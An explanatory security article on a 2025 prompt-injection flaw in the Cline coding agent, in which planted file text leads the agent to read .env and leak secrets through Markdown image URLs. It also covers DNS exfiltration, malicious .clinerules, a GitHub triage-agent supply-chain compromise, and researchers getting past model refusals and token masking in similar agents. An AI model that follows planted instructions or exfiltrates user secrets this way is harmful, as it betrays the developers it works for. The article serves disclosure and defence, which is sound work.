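# How Prompt Injection Could Make the Cline Coding Agent Leak Data: The August 2025 Disclosure

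## What is Cline, and what was the Month of AI Bugs?

Cline is an open-source coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry out a developer's request. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text planted in a file could make Cline read a user's secrets and send them to an attacker inside the web address of an image. Rehberger had reported the flaw privately on 29 May 2025, and it was still unfixed when he described it in *Cline*, the 27th post in the Month of AI Bugs, a series on his blog Embrace the Red. He staged the leak using a dummy secret that he had put on a machine.

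### An agent with the user's own access

Cline began as Claude Dev, an extension for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, and the marketplace address linked from its documentation still ends in "claude-dev". The current name is short for "CLI aNd Editor", according to Cline's README. A CLI, or command-line interface, is the window where developers type commands to the computer. According to the licence notice in an older copy of the README, Cline Bot Inc. holds the copyright and releases the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute it.

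In his post, Rehberger wrote that Cline had more than 2 million downloads, according to its website, and over 47,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. A star is a user's bookmark, and neither number shows how many people use the agent in a given week. Amplifying's *Cline*, an entry in an index of coding tools, lists more than 8 million installs in June 2026 and 69,314 stars.

A developer opens the Cline extension in the editor's sidebar and describes a job in ordinary language. According to Cline's documentation, the agent can then read and write files, run terminal commands, operate a web browser, and call outside tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to databases, documentation and other services. The user chooses the model and supplies an API key, a password-like code that identifies a paying customer to the model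 provider. Cline runs on the user's machine, and its makers promise that users' code never touches their servers. That promise covers only Cline's servers, because a cloud-hosted model still has to receive the text of any file it works on, and the extension can also contact other addresses from the user's computer.

Autonomous programs of this kind have traditionally run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a mistake cannot reach the rest of the computer. Cline's makers draw this contrast in the README and offer human approval of "every file change and terminal command" instead. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a security analysis of add-on instruction packages for agents, observes that an agent without isolation has the same access to files and the network as its user. Cline's security therefore depends heavily on which actions trigger a request for approval. The README's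 phrase does not cover reading a file, because reading changes nothing on the disk.

### The loop

A language model only produces text, so Cline runs a loop that carries out the actions described in that text. Suppose a developer asks why a login test fails. Cline sends the model that request, along with its standing instructions and a description of each tool the model may call. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. In this case, it names the file-reading tool and the location of the test. Cline carries out the call, adds the file's contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model may then call tools to read a second file, make an edit and rerun the test, and Cline adds each result to the conversation in the same way. The loop ends when the model gives its final answer, which Cline displays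 in its chat box.

Other coding agents work similarly. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to a rival product, describes the work as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, in phases that blend together.

Security depends on where the text in the conversation comes from. The developer in the example typed one sentence, but after a few turns, most of the text the model receives may come from files, which the developer may not have written or even opened. Some will have arrived with a downloaded library or a colleague's changes. Text can also come from outside the files. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about this class of attack since 2022, lists web pages, GitHub issues, pasted bug reports and automated messages from Slack or Discord among the other routes in *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025). Rehberger's post adds MCP servers.

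### How text in a file becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if its user had written it. It works because of how the conversation reaches the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that standing instructions, the user's request, earlier turns, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning all arrive as one continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

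Developers try to mark the parts of the stream with role tags, using one kind for the user's words and another for material that a tool has fetched. They also train models to use the fetched material without obeying it. But the tags are just more text in the same stream, and Ye and colleagues found that models infer where a passage came from largely by how it sounds. A command in a file can therefore gain a user's authority if it reads like a user's request.

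Programmers sometimes compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, a website's search box and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the search term to the database separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) rejected the comparison in a warning that Mitchell (2025), in *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches*, reported on 8 December 2025. According to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, current models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt". Models often ignore orders planted in a file, but the maker of an agent cannot count on this and has to limit what the agent can do when the model follows one.

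### What there is to steal

Data exfiltration means sending private data to a place an attacker can read. It requires access to the data and a way to send it out, and a coding agent may have both. Li sorts the likely targets into three groups: login credentials in files at predictable locations, environment variables, and the project's source code. Li adds that stolen source code travels over the same network channels the agent uses for legitimate work, which makes the transfer hard to distinguish from ordinary operation.

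Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers use them to keep secrets out of the source code, and according to Li, they commonly hold API keys, database connection details and cloud credentials. Developers commonly list a project's variables in a plain-text file called .env, one per line. Rehberger's demonstration targeted this file. It has the same name in many projects, so an attacker can ask for it without knowing anything about the victim's code. Its contents can be more valuable than the code, because a stranger with a working key can often use the service behind it as if he were the owner.

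Because the secrets are stored in a file, an agent can read them with an ordinary call to its file-reading tool. One setting determines whether the developer learns of that call beforehand.

### Auto-approve

Auto-approve is a Cline setting that lets chosen actions, such as reading files, run without asking the user. Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode* describes a check on every tool call. Before Cline reads or edits a file, runs a command or uses the browser, it checks whether the user has turned on auto-approve for that category. "Read project files" covers reading, listing and searching in the workspace, the folder open in the editor. "Read all files" extends this permission to the rest of the computer, but works only if "Read project files" is also on. Edits and terminal commands work the same way, each with a basic switch and a broader one that depends on it. YOLO mode approves everything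 at once, and Cline's makers label it dangerous.

Cline's documentation recommends turning on "Read project files" as a good default and leaving edits, commands, the browser and MCP off until the user has a specific reason to enable them. This is sensible protection against an agent's mistakes, since reading destroys nothing, but it is weaker against prompt injection because a .env file usually sits in the project folder, where Cline could then read it without asking. Rehberger urged Cline's makers to consider disabling auto-approve by default, which suggests that some of it was on by default in the version he tested. The documentation's overview page states that "Every action requires your explicit approval", but this is true only if the user leaves auto-approve off.

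Cline has no fixed list of safe terminal commands. The model flags whether each command it proposes needs approval, and the examples in the guide come with a warning that they are not guarantees. A user who auto-approves "safe" commands therefore relies on the judgement of the model, which planted text may already have misled.

### Rehberger and the series

Rehberger came to language models from conventional security work. His *Speaker Profile* from the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, credits him with over twenty years in the field. He set up red teams, which attack their own employer's systems to find weak points, at Uber and in Microsoft's Azure Data division, and the profile lists him as Red Team Director at Electronic Arts. He also contributed to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE, and to ATLAS, its counterpart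 for AI systems.

By the summer of 2025, Rehberger had a long record of work on prompt injection. Willison's *19 posts tagged “johann-rehberger”* includes data leaks through images in GitHub Copilot Chat (June 2024), Google AI Studio (August 2024) and Anthropic's Claude app for iOS (December 2024), so the type of flaw found in Cline was already familiar. Willison, who shares many of Rehberger's concerns, described him in August 2026 as "one of the most credible prompt injection researchers active today".

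The Month of AI Bugs followed the format of earlier projects in which researchers published a flaw a day to put public pressure on companies that, in their view, ignored private reports. The researcher H. D. Moore ran a Month of Browser Bugs in 2006, and others followed with months devoted to operating-system kernels, Apple software and the programming language PHP. Rehberger's aims were a little wider. He wrote on the series' home page, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), that vendors had already fixed many of the flaws, that he also wanted to expose cases in which vendors did not respond, and that the industry needed to assess and repair reported flaws faster.

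Publishing this way is compatible with coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to the product's maker first and going public after a fix or a deadline. Ninety days is a common deadline. Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero applied it strictly from its launch in 2014, and Willison mentions periods of 90 or 120 days for the flaws in Rehberger's series. The waiting period gives the maker time to protect users before attackers learn of the problem. If the maker does nothing, publication after the deadline lets users take their own precautions. But publishing an unfixed flaw also informs attackers, so Rehberger cut the core of the planted text from the Cline post.

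Most posts are structured like Embrace the Red's *AWS Kiro*, the episode before Cline's, which has an episode number, an explanation of the weakness, a demonstration with a video, advice on fixes, and an account of the dealings with the vendor. The final list in Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* has 29 entries, of which 24 concern coding agents and cover twelve products. Windsurf has four posts, Amp, Devin, Google Jules and Amazon Q Developer have three each, OpenHands has two, and Cline is one of six products with a single post. The number of posts is a poor measure of how secure each product was. For example, Rehberger had reported other flaws in Cline on the same day in May, and none of them has its own entry. The other five posts cover ChatGPT's stored chats, a file-access server from Anthropic, research agents, the general-purpose agent Manus, and AgentHopper, an experimental AI virus that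 served as the finale.

Rehberger later summarized the findings in a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, titled *Agentic ProbLLMs*, and in a conference paper with the same main title. The abstract of *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) reports over two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities in coding assistants, with vendors' reactions ranging from rapid fixes to no response.

The Cline post almost certainly dates from 27 August 2025. Willison's list of the first fifteen posts has one for each day from 1 to 15 August, and the wrap-up followed on 30 August, after 29 episodes, which puts the 27th episode on 27 August. The disclosure deadline also supports that date, because Rehberger wrote that more than 90 days had passed since the private report of 29 May, and the ninetieth day was 27 August.

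## How did a file make Cline send out a user's secrets?

Rehberger needed only two files for his demonstration. The file demo.md contained the planted text, and a .env file held a dummy secret. He asked Cline to explain demo.md, an ordinary request about a file from a downloaded project. He reported on Embrace the Red that Cline then leaked the secret without requiring his approval.

### From a question to a leak

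Combined with the loop in which Cline normally works, Rehberger's account gives the following sequence:

1. The user asks Cline to explain demo.md. The model calls the file-reading tool, and Cline adds the file's contents to the conversation.
2. The model follows the planted text and calls the file-reading tool again, this time for .env.
3. Cline reads .env and adds its contents, including the secret, to the conversation.
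4. The model writes an answer that includes a Markdown image, which is an image written as text with a web address. The secret is at the end of the address.
5. The chat window displays the answer. To show the image, it requests the full address from the attacker's server, which logs it.

Anyone who opened demo.md would have seen the planted text, but people ask an agent to explain a file largely so that they don't have to read it. The lines that Rehberger left in his post show that the text took effect when someone asked for an explanation or analysis of the file. They also show that it ended with an instruction to print a short phrase, presumably so that he could tell whether the model had followed the text to the end.

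This was a single demonstration, using a file that Rehberger wrote for the purpose. His post includes a short video, but in the text he did not name the model or the version of Cline, or report how many attempts he made or how many worked. The choice of model could matter a good deal. When he tried the same kind of leak on the coding agent Amp, the model refused at first and he had to find a roundabout way to make it search for the secret, as he described in Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*. The Cline demonstration shows that the leak could happen, but not how often it would. Even a low success rate would not be very reassuring, because an attacker who plants text in a public project gets another attempt each time someone asks an agent about it, without any further work.

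### What the attacker's server receives

Markdown formats text with ordinary characters, such as asterisks around a word to make it italic. An image is written as an exclamation mark, followed by a description in square brackets and a web address in parentheses. Language models often write Markdown, and chat programs convert it for display. In Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Rehberger explained that many programs turn a Markdown image into an HTML image tag, the code that web pages use for pictures. The browser then connects to the address without a click.

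A web address can carry data as well as a location. Whatever follows a question mark is extra information for the server, which is how a search engine receives a search term. Suppose that a .env file has one line, which sets API_KEY to dummy-secret-123, and that the attacker controls attacker.example. (Internet standards reserve names ending in .example for documentation, so no real site has this one.) When the chat window loads the image, the server's log gains a line like this:

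```
203.0.113.25 [27/Aug/2025:10:15:02] "GET /logo.png?q=API_KEY%3Ddummy-secret-123" 404
```

The line begins with the network address of the user's computer and the time. It then shows a request for a picture called logo.png and, after "q=", the whole line from the .env file, with %3D standing for the equals sign. The attacker only has to read the log to get the secret. The 404 at the end means the server had no such picture, but the secret had already arrived with the request.

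The user might see a broken image, or notice nothing unusual if the server returned a picture. HTTPS encryption would not help, because it hides the address only from onlookers, and the attacker owns the server that receives it.

### Why Cline did not ask first

Cline's approval check runs only when the model calls a tool, and the only tool calls in Rehberger's demonstration were the file reads. An image in an answer is part of the answer's text, not a tool call, and Cline displays answers without asking for approval, as any chat program does.

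This would be harmless if the chat box displayed only text. But Agent Safehouse's *Cline -- Sandbox Analysis Report* (2026), which reviewed the source code as of February 2026, describes Cline's sidebar as a webview, a web page that runs inside VS Code. A web page fetches images as it displays them, so an answer that includes an image can open a network connection. The panel makes that connection after the model has finished writing, without using a tool. Switching off "Use the browser" would not have protected a user, because that permission covers only the tool the model uses to fetch and search web pages.

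The combination was already well known. Willison (2024) had written that any chat interface has this vulnerability if it handles both private and untrusted data and supports Markdown images, as Cline did.

### What turning off auto-approve changes

Cline's default settings at the time made the attack easier. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, audited the extension between 22 and 24 August 2025, a few days before Rehberger published. Its *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025) reports that "Auto-Approve" and "Safe Commands" were both on by default. Auto-Approve was a master switch over the settings for each kind of action. Mindgard did not list the default for reading files, but Rehberger reported that Cline read .env without approval, which suggests that this setting was also on, at least in his installation.

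When Safe Commands was on, Cline ran any terminal command the model labelled safe. Mindgard used this to send out a key through a domain-name lookup instead of an image.

With auto-approve off, Cline has to ask before it reads .env. A developer who has just asked for an explanation of demo.md then sees a request to open an unrelated file full of passwords and has a good chance to refuse. But turning off auto-approve only for file reading may not be enough, because Cline's standing instructions to the model, which Mindgard quoted, list reading files among the safe operations for a terminal command. Cline could therefore still read .env through a terminal command without asking.

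Rehberger was clear that requiring approval is only a partial protection. It limits what an attacker can pull into the conversation, but it doesn't protect secrets that are already there. Suppose a developer asks Cline why a program cannot reach its database and lets it read .env, which may well contain the answer. An hour later, in the same conversation, the developer asks Cline to explain a file from a downloaded library and approves reading that too. Both approvals are reasonable, but the password from .env is still in the conversation when the model reads the text planted in the library file. The model can then put the password in an image address without another tool call, so Cline doesn't ask for approval.

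Starting a new conversation before examining unfamiliar files should reduce this risk, because the model would no longer receive the old secrets. Users can also list files in .clineignore, which Agent Safehouse describes as a way to restrict what the agent can access. That could keep .env out of the conversation, but not a password that the user pastes in with an error message.

Approving requests also takes attention. Cline's documentation recommends auto-approve to people who keep clicking "approve" for the same safe operations, and someone used to clicking it may not read each request closely.

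### Stopping the image from loading

Rehberger's main recommendation was that Cline stop displaying images from untrusted domains, which he put ahead of changing the auto-approve default. He suggested using VS Code's list of domains that the user trusts, though he was not sure that an extension could. Otherwise, Cline could ask before loading an image or leave out images from untrusted domains.

GitHub had already dealt with a similar flaw in the same editor. Its Copilot Chat extension also displayed Markdown images, and Rehberger showed that a comment in a source file could make it send out parts of the earlier conversation. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, he reported this on 25 February 2024, and GitHub confirmed the bug on 6 March and the fix on 12 June, 108 days after his report, although Rehberger later said GitHub had fixed it promptly. It seemed to him that Copilot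 Chat had stopped displaying Markdown images at all, while Willison wrote that GitHub had disabled those pointing to untrusted domains. Either change would have blocked an image on an attacker's own domain, and GitHub had made the fix almost a year before Rehberger wrote to Cline.

Asking before loading is gentler, since users can still see the pictures they want. But it depends on the user noticing that something is wrong with a long web address, and an attacker can have the model encode the secret so that it looks like the random characters many addresses contain. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking. This objection is weaker for a coding agent, because explanations of code seldom need a picture from the web. A request to load one would be rare, and perhaps odd enough to make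 the user look closely.

A content security policy is a rule attached to a web page that limits where the page may load things from. The browser enforces it, so the decision is not left to the user or the model, and planted text cannot override the rule even if it manipulates the model. Microsoft used such a policy in May 2023 to stop its Bing Chat assistant from loading images in general, after a report from Rehberger that he recalled in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

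VS Code extensions can set a policy that limits what their panels can load. VS Code's *Webview API* guide starts with a policy that blocks everything and then allows what the extension needs. But its sample policy allows images from "https:", which matches any https address under W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the draft standard for these policies. An extension that copied the sample would still load the attacker's image if the attacker's server supported https, as most do. To stop the leak, the policy would have to limit images to the extension's own files or a short list of outside sites. Cline's panel loaded the image when Rehberger tested it, whatever policy it had.

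The standard recommends these policies as an additional layer of defence, not the first. A strict policy in Cline's panel would have stopped the leak through images, but the model could still have followed the planted text and read .env, and an attacker could have looked for another way to send the data out, such as a terminal command. Blocking all remote images would still have been a simple fix, and Cline's users would have lost very little.

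### When an attacker can use an allowed site

Some chat products need images from the web, so their makers keep an allow-list of sites the program may contact. This is safe only if outsiders cannot use any of those sites to collect data.

ChatGPT had such a check from December 2023. Rehberger explained how he got past it in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, the opening episode of the Month of AI Bugs. He needed a site that ChatGPT treated as safe, that could receive data through an ordinary web request, and that would let him see what had arrived. The domain windows.net met all three conditions. Microsoft owns it, and its Azure cloud service gives customers storage at addresses under the domain and lets them read the logs. Rehberger opened a storage account there, and a planted instruction made ChatGPT request an image from it with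 the user's recent chat history in the address, which he could then read in his account's logs.

He had reported this bypass, along with others, to OpenAI in October 2024, and it still worked when he prepared the post. OpenAI added protections that stopped it around August 2025, according to his later account on Embrace The Red.

Other companies have made similar mistakes, several of which Willison has collected. Superhuman, an email assistant, allowed images from docs.google.com, where anyone can create a form that stores what it receives. Salesforce left a domain on its allow-list after the registration had expired, and researchers bought it. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an allowed Teams address forwarded requests to any server an attacker chose. Nudge Security's *CamoLeak* (2025) describes another leak in Copilot Chat that year, this time through GitHub's own image proxy, a server that fetches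 pictures for users. Allow-lists still stop the simplest version of the attack, in which the image sits on a domain the attacker has just registered. But the maker has to know what strangers can do on every listed site, and keep checking.

OpenAI has since switched from checking sites to checking exact addresses. Under the system it described in January 2026, ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that address on the public web. An address with a new secret added to the end would almost never pass this test, even on a reputable site. If an address fails, ChatGPT has to look for another source or show the user a warning.

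The method is much stricter, but Rehberger pointed out that data could still leak slowly. An attacker with a large website could choose 36 pages that the crawler has already found, one for each letter and digit, and have the model request them in an order that spells out the secret. A 40-character key would take 40 requests instead of one, and a key that mixes upper- and lowercase letters would need 62 pages. Browsers make this harder because they may not fetch a page again when a character repeats, and requests can arrive out of order. Rehberger suggested that OpenAI could also stop an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make the attack less practical but not impossible.

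## How did Cline's makers respond?

On 29 May 2025, Rehberger reported the image leak through the security tab of Cline's GitHub page, where a report stays private between the researcher and the project's maintainers until the maintainers publish it. He reported other flaws the same day and waited for a response. According to his account on Embrace the Red, nobody seemed to be checking the reports and deciding how urgent they were.

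After 35 days, around 3 July, someone opened a public issue on Cline's GitHub page complaining that security reports were "not being looked at". The issue was acted on and closed the same day, but no discussion of the flaws followed. Rehberger published in late August, after the 90 days had passed.

The complaint was closed quickly, so Cline's makers probably knew about it. Someone on the project presumably read it about eight weeks before the post came out, which left time to reply even if a fix would take longer. But this account comes only from Rehberger, and Cline's makers do not seem to have published their own. They may have read the report and thought it unimportant, or closed the complaint without opening the reports behind it.

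Rehberger urged the project to dedicate resources to security engineering, because the image leak was not the only flaw he had reported that was still unresolved. Cline has raised $32 million from investors, so it could presumably afford to do this. Rehberger's post did not describe the other flaws, but a slide in his December 2025 talk *Agentic ProbLLMs* listed Cline among the agents with arbitrary code execution vulnerabilities, alongside GitHub Copilot, Google Jules and others. Such a flaw lets an attacker run commands of their choice on the user's computer, which is usually worse than leaking one file. The slide gives no date or details for Cline, so it is unclear whether this was one of the flaws he had reported in May.

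### Has Cline fixed the image leak?

There is no public record of a fix. Releasebot's *Cline Release Notes*, a copy of the makers' notes, covers versions 4.1.13 to 4.1.28, from August to November 2026. Several entries concern security. For example, Cline now removes passwords from the repository addresses it sends to the model, and on Windows it no longer runs a program that a hostile project has disguised as a common tool such as git.exe. No entry concerns remote images in the chat panel, but a fix from the year before these versions would not appear there.

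The leak also does not seem to have a CVE, a public identifier for a known software vulnerability. cvelogic's *cline CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* has two entries, both from 2026. One is for a flaw in a project-management server, and the other is for DSAI-Cline, apparently a modified version of the agent. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* also has two entries, neither about images, but it covers Cline's command-line version, not the VS Code extension.

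These gaps are weak evidence that the leak still works, because developers can fix a flaw without announcing it. Cline has also rebuilt the extension since Rehberger tested it. The company says on its blog that it moved 11 million users to new underlying software, which could have removed the leak by accident or carried it over unnoticed.

The status of the image leak is therefore undocumented. Users can test their own version by asking Cline to display an image from a server they control and checking the server's log for a request. If one arrives without Cline asking for permission, the panel still loads remote images.

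### Was the silence a one-off?

Cline's makers were similarly silent after two later reports. Mindgard reported the flaws it found in its August 2025 audit on 27 August, almost certainly the day Rehberger's post appeared. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported a flaw in Cline's release process on 1 January 2026, as he recounted in *Clinejection* (2026).

| Researcher | Private report | First reply about the flaws | Wait |
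|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger | 29 May 2025 | None before publication | More than 90 days |
| Mindgard | 27 August 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 63 days |
| Khan | 1 January 2026 | 10 February 2026 | 40 days |

Cline replied to Mindgard and Khan only after each had gone public in some way. Mindgard emailed Cline's support address three times without an answer, then asked on LinkedIn on 28 October whether anyone had a direct contact. Cline's vice president of engineering replied the next day. Khan emailed the company's security address, wrote to one of its developers and messaged its chief executive on X. The only response was an email with a ticket number that looked automatic, so Khan published on 9 February.

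Three researchers had the same trouble within about eight months, and all of them had used the private GitHub channel that Cline offered for such reports. Cline may have handled other reports well, since researchers seldom write blog posts about reports that went smoothly.

### What Mindgard found

Mindgard found four flaws in two days and rated three of them critical. One flaw could leak the .env file through DNS exfiltration, in which the victim's computer looks up a domain name that contains the stolen data. When the computer looks up a name such as secret.attacker.example, the query reaches the name server for attacker.example, whose owner can log the whole name, including the secret.

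In Mindgard's test, text planted in a source file led Cline to put the first line of .env, which contained an OpenAI key, into a domain name. Cline then tried to reach that domain with ping, a command that checks whether a machine responds. The ping failed because no such machine existed, but the lookup had already exposed the key.

The other two critical flaws let an attacker run commands. Cline reads a project's standing instructions from a folder called .clinerules, which a hostile project can supply. Mindgard used this folder to make the model mark every command as safe, and Cline then ran a download command that would normally have needed the user's approval. Mindgard also split a harmful action into pieces that looked harmless when the model judged them one at a time. The remaining flaw was minor. An error message revealed which company made a free model that Cline offered under a code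 name.

In the email of 29 October, the vice president acknowledged the flaws and confirmed that Cline had dealt with the error message. The vice president said Cline would update its documentation and guidance to address the prompt injection flaws, but did not commit to changing the software. Mindgard replied that Cline should fix these flaws itself and not leave the defence to the companies that supply the models, but got no answer.

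Much depends on who is responsible for prompt injection. Cline cannot retrain another company's model, but the approval check, the rules folder and the chat panel are all part of its own software. Better guidance might persuade some users to turn off auto-approve, though it would not help those who never read it.

Two days after the email, Mindgard repeated its attacks on version 3.35.0, and they failed. In the DNS test, Cline pointed out the attempted injection and declined to follow it. In the rules-folder test, it also recognized the malicious command. In the split-command test, it ignored the planted instructions without saying why.

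Cline did not explain what it had changed, and Mindgard did not investigate the changes in depth. The refusals may have come from new instructions to the model or from a better model. Mindgard warned that variations on its attacks might still work. Mindgard did not report testing the image leak. A more cautious model would probably make that leak rarer but not impossible.

### The release-process flaw of 2026

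Khan's report was about a different flaw, in the automated jobs that Cline's makers ran on GitHub. On 21 December 2025 they had added an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to triage new public issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands, so an attacker could take control of the agent through text in an issue's title.

The triage agent had few permissions, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the nightly job that published test versions of Cline. An attacker could use the agent to plant altered files in the cache. When the nightly job loaded them, the files could copy its publishing tokens, the password-like codes that allow someone to release a new version. Khan found that the tokens for test versions also worked for the main product, so a thief could have sent a malicious update to millions of developers.

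Somebody attacked the repository before Khan published. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the events from archived GitHub activity. On 28 January, 27 days after Khan's private report and 12 days before the public post, an unknown user opened an issue with planted instructions in its title. Bargury concluded that the attacker had probably copied the method from Khan's experiments in a public test copy of Cline's repository.

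An attacker had the method while the report was still supposed to be private, which complicates the usual worry that publication helps attackers. The attacker probably learned it from Khan's public test copy. Cline could still have prevented the attack by switching off the triage agent in the first weeks of January. The evidence that the attacker took the tokens on this occasion is circumstantial, though fairly strong. Khan had noticed suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February but could not tell how the intruder had got in.

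Cline's makers removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes of Khan's publication and began replacing the tokens, according to the company's post-mortem, which skybrian (2026) quoted in *Postmortem*. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working tokens, and passed the warning on to Cline. The company replied the next day that it had replaced all the tokens.

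Cline's team had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install Cline's command-line version, and missed the exposed one. They had checked their work on an npm page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed token.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorized version of the command-line program. Its only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent, according to the advisory reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the correct token. In the meantime, users downloaded the unauthorized version roughly 4,000 times, according to the security company StepSecurity, as quoted in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.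 Cline said the incident did not affect its extensions for VS Code and the JetBrains editors.

Cline's makers stressed that the package delivered no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, nevertheless classifies the package as malicious, and Bargury thought the advisory's "low" severity rating was far too mild. Bargury has the better case, because installing an AI agent on thousands of computers without permission is not harmless, and someone could have used the same token to publish a version that stole every user's keys.

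### What Cline promised, and what followed

On 11 February, Cline told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable" and that it should not have taken publication to get the flaw fixed. It promised to promptly triage reports sent through GitHub or to its security inbox. After the unauthorized release, it added that Khan had been right to doubt whether all the tokens were gone. Nothing in the messages Khan published concerned the reports Rehberger had sent the previous May.

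Among the concrete changes, Cline stopped using the shared cache in jobs that handle publishing tokens. It also switched its npm releases to OpenID Connect, which issues a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no long-lasting token to steal or forget. These measures protect the delivery of Cline to its users but don't affect what the running agent does with planted text.

Cline now asks anyone who finds a potential vulnerability to report it through a responsible disclosure programme, according to the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* on its website. Many AI companies have no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) took 264 companies from a market analyst's product lists and looked for reporting channels on bug bounty platforms, in web searches and on the companies' own sites. They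 found none for 96 of the companies, or 36%.

Cline appeared better off than those companies because it had a private reporting channel when Rehberger wrote in May 2025. But the study counted channels without testing whether anyone answered them. A researcher may even lose time by reporting through an unread channel, because they have a reason to wait for a reply before going public.

Piao and colleagues also found that companies treated prompt injection as a valid subject for a report less consistently (71%) than flaws described in traditional security terms (90%). The image leak fits both descriptions, since planted text starts it and the result is ordinary data theft. Cline did not discuss Rehberger's report with him, but there is no sign that it rejected the report as out of scope.

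The best evidence that Cline has improved is its response to a flaw in Kanban, its project-management feature. The security company Oasis found that any website a developer visited could connect to Kanban's server on the developer's own computer, read the agent's conversations and send it commands. Layani (2026) reported on 7 May in *Cross the Cline* that Oasis had told Cline about the flaw before publishing and that version 0.1.66 fixed it. Layani also told Infosecurity Magazine, for *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents*, that the team "responded very quickly". Rapid7's copy of the flaw's CVE entry lists no public patch, perhaps because the text predates the fix.

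Two months later, on 8 July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59723* (2026) described a similar mistake in another part of Cline. The server behind a dashboard called Cline Hub also accepted connections without checking which website they came from. Cline's makers had evidently missed this instance when they repaired Kanban, but they fixed it in version 3.0.30 and issued an advisory.

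## How does Cline compare with the other coding agents in the series?

On 26 May 2025, three days before he wrote to Cline's makers, Rehberger told Anthropic about a similar flaw in its coding agent, Claude Code. Planted text could make either agent leak a secret from .env without asking the user. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Anthropic rated its flaw as high severity and reported it fixed on 6 June, 11 days after he disclosed it. Cline's makers had not discussed their flaw with him by late August.

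The table groups seven products from the series by how the data got out. The dates come from Rehberger's posts, except those for Amazon Q Developer, which come from *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS.

| Product | Route | Reported | Outcome | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Markdown image | 29 May 2025 | No fix after more than 90 days | None found |
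| Amp | Markdown image | 14 June 2025 | Fixed quickly | None mentioned |
| OpenHands | Markdown image | 13 March 2025 | No fix after almost five months | None mentioned |
| Devin | Markdown image, terminal commands, browser | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged, then no answer for about four months | None mentioned |
| Cursor | Image inside a diagram | 30 June 2025 | Resolved 7 July, released 29 July | CVE-2025-54132 |
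| Claude Code | DNS | 26 May 2025 | Fixed 6 June | CVE-2025-55284 |
| Amazon Q Developer | DNS | Before 29 July 2025 | Fixed 29 July | None |

Google Jules and Windsurf also leaked data. Willison lists two routes for Jules: Markdown images and a tool for viewing web pages. The security company HiddenLayer separately found a Windsurf leak in which a README file made the agent put a key from .env into a web request. The attack worked even with automatic execution switched off. HiddenLayer reported it on 1 August 2025 and had received no reply by 17 October, when it published its *SAI Security Advisory* (2025).

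### How the data got out

OpenHands is the closest parallel to Cline. It is also an open-source agent whose chat displayed remote images, and Rehberger's target was a GitHub access token stored in the agent's container. The model refused when the planted text asked for the token directly, but it complied when Rehberger had it search for "hp_", part of the "ghp_" prefix on GitHub's personal tokens. OpenHands also masks the token when it recognizes it in the output, so he had the agent encode the token in Base64, which writes the same data in different characters. Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* shows the encoded token arriving in his server's log.

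Cursor's leak was less obvious. Its chat could draw diagrams from Mermaid, a simple text format for flowcharts, and a box in a diagram could contain an image from any website. Rehberger used this to steal an API key from a configuration file and, in a second demonstration, the notes Cursor had stored about its user. He noted in Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* that the diagram appeared all at once, so the user could not watch the stolen data being written out. Cursor shipped a fix in version 1.3, but it evidently did not fully solve the problem, since a vulnerability entry that GCVE (2025) published on 3 October describes the same kind of leak in versions up to 1.6.

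Claude Code asked for approval before running most terminal commands, but some were exempt. Rehberger found the list of exempt commands in the program's code and asked Claude which ones an attacker could abuse. Claude picked out ping, nslookup, host and dig, which all look up domain names. It refused his first, direct attempts to take the key, so he used text-search commands that reached .env without naming it in full.

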